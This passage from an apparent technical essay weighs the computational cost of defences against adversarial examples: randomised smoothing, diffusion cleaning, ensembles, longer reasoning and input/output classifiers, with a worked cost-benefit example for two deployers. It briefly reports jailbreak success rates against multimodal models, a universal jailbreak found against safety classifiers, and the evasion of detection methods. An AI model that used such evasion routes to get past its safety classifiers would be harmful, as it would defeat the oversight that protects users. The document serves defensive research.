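The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes several real evasion attacks in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. In one case, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. In another, researchers searched 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

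Attackers try to fool image classifiers, especially when money is involved. But a wig or a cropped logo changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, and adversarial training against changes of up to 8/255 gives no guarantee against larger ones. A product team therefore can't assume that a network with 67% robust accuracy will stop 67% of the attacks on its product.

NIST lists three classes of defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that no allowed change to an input can alter the model's answer. It says adversarial training is expensive and usually lowers clean accuracy. It also warns that adversarial training may become prohibitively expensive for models that combine text, images and sound, because there are more combinations to defend. Formal verification is also hard to scale, and in other fields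 people mostly use it where regulation requires it.

NIST attributes the extra computation for all three defences to training. This is true of adversarial training, but randomised smoothing needs most of its extra computation to answer queries.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class has probability $p$ under that noise, no change with an $\ell_2$ size below

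$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $p = 0.84$ gives about 1. This holds for every attack. It doesn't require an adversarially trained network, though the network has to cope with noise.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation because the program has to estimate $p$ by sampling. If 100 copies all get the same answer, the program can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/100} \approx 0.933$, which gives $R = 1.5\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a quarter of the full brightness range, the guaranteed radius is 0.375. For a CIFAR-10 image, that covers a change of up to 1.7/255 to every pixel value.

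An attack at the usual budget of 8/255 can move the image by 1.74. To guarantee the answer against a change that large with $\sigma = 0.5$, $p$ has to be at least 0.99975, and confirming this takes about 27,000 noisy copies that all receive the same label. Few images would be classified that consistently under such strong noise. In practice, smoothing guarantees the answer for some images against fairly small changes.

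### Cleaning the input, and combining networks

A diffusion model can clean an image before classification. The program adds noise to the image, which may mask the attacker's changes, and the model then removes the noise. If removing it takes 20 steps and each step needs as much computation as one pass of the classifier, a query needs 21 times as much computation as before.

The classifier needs no adversarial training, but an attacker who has the weights can include the cleaning step in the attack, much as Athalye and colleagues did with random resizing. The evidence is stronger for cleaning combined with smoothing. NIST cites work that gets robustness guarantees by putting a pretrained diffusion model in front of an ordinary accurate classifier, but the diffusion model must then clean every noisy copy of the input.

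An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, so using two networks of the same size instead of one doubles the computation per query. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) tested pairs of WideResNets on CIFAR-10. Without adversarial training, their accuracy was close to zero once the attack ran for long enough. Attacking and training the pair as a single network made it robust, and more so than one wider network with about the same number of parameters. Adversarially training the two networks separately and then combining them didn't give the same benefit. All the adversarially trained versions, including the pairs, lost roughly 10 points of accuracy on clean images.

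### More computation at the time of the query

Language models can use extra computation to reason before they answer. Zaremba and colleagues found in 2025 that longer reasoning made a model more robust to many text jailbreaks but helped much less with altered images. Even with the most reasoning they reported, the success rate of attacks on o1-v, an OpenAI model that accepts images, fell only from 46% to 39%.

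McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, propose an explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). Under this hypothesis, a model can resist an attack by reasoning only if it still understands the altered input well enough to follow instructions about it. Extra reasoning should therefore help most when the model has already seen similar attacks in training.

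The experiment compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA's image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers for the language model, had some adversarial fine-tuning. Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training both when its encoder learned from web images and when the full model learned to follow instructions. Each model chose one of 30 labels for each of 200 photographs, either immediately, with at most 5 tokens of output, or after reasoning, with at most 500.

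| Model | Clean images, immediate answer | Clean images, after reasoning | Attacked images, immediate answer | Attacked images, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On attacked images, reasoning added 6.5 points for the ordinary model and 9.5 and 11 points for the two adversarially trained models. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but the contrast between the models is less certain. With 200 images, 6.5 and 9.5 points are 13 and 19 extra correct answers, and a difference of six could easily be chance. Results for two much larger models without this adversarial training agree better with the hypothesis. Reasoning added half a point for a 90-billion-parameter Llama model and 5 points for a 72-billion-parameter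 Qwen model, and neither gain was significant.

These images came from attacks on other models, so the test wasn't adaptive. McDonald and colleagues also ran PGD directly on the three LLaVA models, with a very large budget of 64/255. To add computation, they repeated part of the prompt up to five times. This raised the average number of steps in a successful attack from 25 to 63 for Delta2-LLaVA, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA-v1.5. However, the repeated text contained the right answer, such as that the ball in the picture was round. This usefully tests whether a model can follow instructions under attack, but a real product wouldn't have the answer in advance.

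Reasoning uses a hundred times as many output tokens, but the cost rises by less than that because the model also has to read the image and the question. If those take up 700 tokens, going from 5 to 500 output tokens raises the total from 705 to 1,200, or by 70%. The user still waits longer, since the model writes its answer one token at a time.

### Separate input and output classifiers

Developers can also leave the main model unchanged and have a smaller model check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that such checks increased computation per query by 23.7% and the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier, stricter version without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on most forbidden questions. A participant in a later public challenge found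 one.

Anthropic's 2026 successor screens all traffic with a very light classifier and passes only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one. Anthropic says this takes 40 times less computation than running its heavier baseline classifier on everything, and the system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. For a service that spends $100 million a year running its models, a 23.7% overhead would cost $23.7 million a year, so this improvement matters much more than the cost of any training run described so far.

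Filtering out adversarial inputs has worked less well for images. NIST cites work by Carlini and Wagner that got past ten detection methods, and a proof by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that researchers assume attackers can bypass any defence outside the model, which forces new defences to be almost perfect and part of the model. That objection is fair for products where the attacker can't see or avoid the filter, but the filter still has to recognise the attack.

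The table compares the defences by the extra computation for each query. The figures for cleaning and reasoning rest on the assumptions above.

| Defence | Extra computation per query | Protection shown | Adaptive attacks | Needs adversarial training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, same network | None | 67.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Has held up | It is the defence |
| Randomised smoothing | 100 to tens of thousands of times | Guarantee for some images against small changes | Proof covers them | No |
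| Diffusion cleaning | About 20 times | Depends heavily on the attack | Weak evidence unless the attack includes the cleaning | No |
| Ensemble of two | 1 time | More robust than one network of equal total size | Near zero accuracy without adversarial training | Yes |
| Longer reasoning | About 0.7 times | 9.5 to 11 points on attacked images | Little tested | Yes, for the clearest gains |
| Input and output classifiers | 24% in 2025, much less in 2026 | Stopped most jailbreaks | People have found ways through | No, for the main model |

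### A decision for two deployers

Grosse and colleagues' rule is that a defence is worth having if it costs less than the losses from the attacks it would prevent, weighted by how likely those attacks are. In its taxonomy, NIST deliberately leaves such decisions to organisations. The example below applies the rule to a small firm whose image classifier answers a million queries a year and to a service that answers 5 billion.

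Both would replace an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with the robust one from 2023. This lowers clean accuracy by 3.6 points and raises accuracy under attack from about zero to 67.3%, with the same computation per query. For now, we assume that real attacks behave like AutoAttack.

| Per year | Small firm | Large service |
|---|---|---|
| Queries (assumed) | 1 million | 5 billion |
| Share of queries that are attacks (assumed) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
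| Loss from a successful attack (assumed) | $50 | $5 |
| **Losses avoided** | **$3,400** | **$16.8 million** |
| Cost of one error on a clean image (assumed) | $0.20 | $0.02 |
| Cost of the added clean errors | $7,200 | $3.6 million |
| Staff time in the first year (assumed) | $10,000 | $2 million |
| Computation for training (assumed) | $30 | $30,000 |
| Extra computation for queries | None | None |
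| **Net result in the first year** | **−$14,000** | **+$11.2 million** |

The small firm shouldn't switch. Staff time is its largest cost in the first year, but even if that were free, the 36,000 extra mistakes on ordinary pictures would cost twice as much as the attacks that switching would prevent. If accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 8.5 points, the average drop Bunzel found on ImageNet, the extra mistakes would cost $17,000.

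For the large service, the decision depends on the losses from attacks. In both columns, a successful attack costs as much as 250 clean errors. Leaving aside the one-off costs, the switch pays if the share of queries that are attacks is above

$$\frac{0.036}{0.673 \times 250} \approx 0.0002,$$

or about 1 in 4,700. The number of queries cancels out of this calculation. A bigger service can spread the cost of staff and training over more queries, but its benefits and its clean errors grow together.

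The most doubtful number is the 67.3%. If the attackers use masks and cropping instead of gradients, the robust network might stop only 10% of their attempts. The large service would then avoid $2.5 million in losses but pay $3.6 million for the added errors, so it shouldn't switch either. To break even in the first year, the network would have to stop about 23% of real attacks. Testing both networks on attacks the service has already caught would give it a better estimate of this share than a leaderboard does.

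The cost of computation hardly affects either decision. At $3 an hour and the GPU speeds assumed earlier, moving the service from the 36-million-parameter network to the 266-million-parameter one would add $700 to $7,000 a year, but the larger network's extra 3.4 points of robustness would avoid another $850,000 in losses. For the small firm, the extra computation would cost at most $1.40 a year. These prices assume that the GPU is always busy. Renting one all year just for this job would cost a firm about $26,000, but it might not need one, because an ordinary processor can handle a query every half minute.

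Running cost can determine whether other defences are worth using. Smoothing with 100 copies of each image would cost the small firm $2 to $22 a year and the service $11,000 to $110,000. With 27,000 copies, the service would pay $3 million to $30 million a year, possibly more than all the losses it could avoid.

The small firm could monitor its queries instead, which is cheaper. It receives about 2,700 a day, and NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need up to 1,000, so an attacker who sent them all at once would be easy to notice. Monitoring wouldn't catch an adversarial example prepared on another network. But Mink and colleagues recommend that companies start with light monitoring, because it doesn't make the model less accurate and shows whether attacks are happening.

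### Do shared models and cheap fine-tuning remove the objection?

A firm can adapt an existing robust network instead of training one from scratch. The RobustBench project offers a software library for downloading many of the networks on its leaderboard. A classifier for CIFAR-10's ten classes is of little use in most products, but an ImageNet network can be a starting point for other kinds of photographs. The firm still has to either include attacks in the fine-tuning or check that ordinary fine-tuning hasn't removed the robustness.

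Reuse worked well in FARE-LLaVA. Its encoder was fine-tuned to give an attacked image nearly the same output as the original encoder gave the clean one, so it could replace the original without any retraining of the language model. When the model answered immediately, the new encoder raised accuracy on attacked images from 38% to 56%. McDonald and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to the encoder of a newer reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters. Longer reasoning had helped little before the fine-tuning, but afterwards it made that model considerably more robust.

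People who consider robustness affordable can therefore argue that one component needs to be made robust only once and can then be shared by many products. Together with the one-step training methods and short fine-tuning runs covered earlier, this answers most of the objection about computation. It also helps with the staff costs that Mink and colleagues' interviewees described, since using a downloaded encoder takes less expertise than building a new defence.

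However, low-compute fine-tuning protects models less than full adversarial training does. Under gradient attacks on four standard tests, the average score was 1.0 for LLaVA-v1.5, 20.1 for the fine-tuned FARE-LLaVA and 61.5 for the fully adversarially trained Delta2-LLaVA. Fine-tuning also reduces accuracy on clean images. FARE-LLaVA was 8 points less accurate than LLaVA-v1.5 when answering immediately, and 11 points less accurate after reasoning. McDonald and colleagues don't recommend adversarial training for every model, and suggest it may be most relevant for security applications.

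For the small firm in the example, a robust model would be worth using only if it lost less than 1.7 points of clean accuracy, even if it were free and took no staff time.
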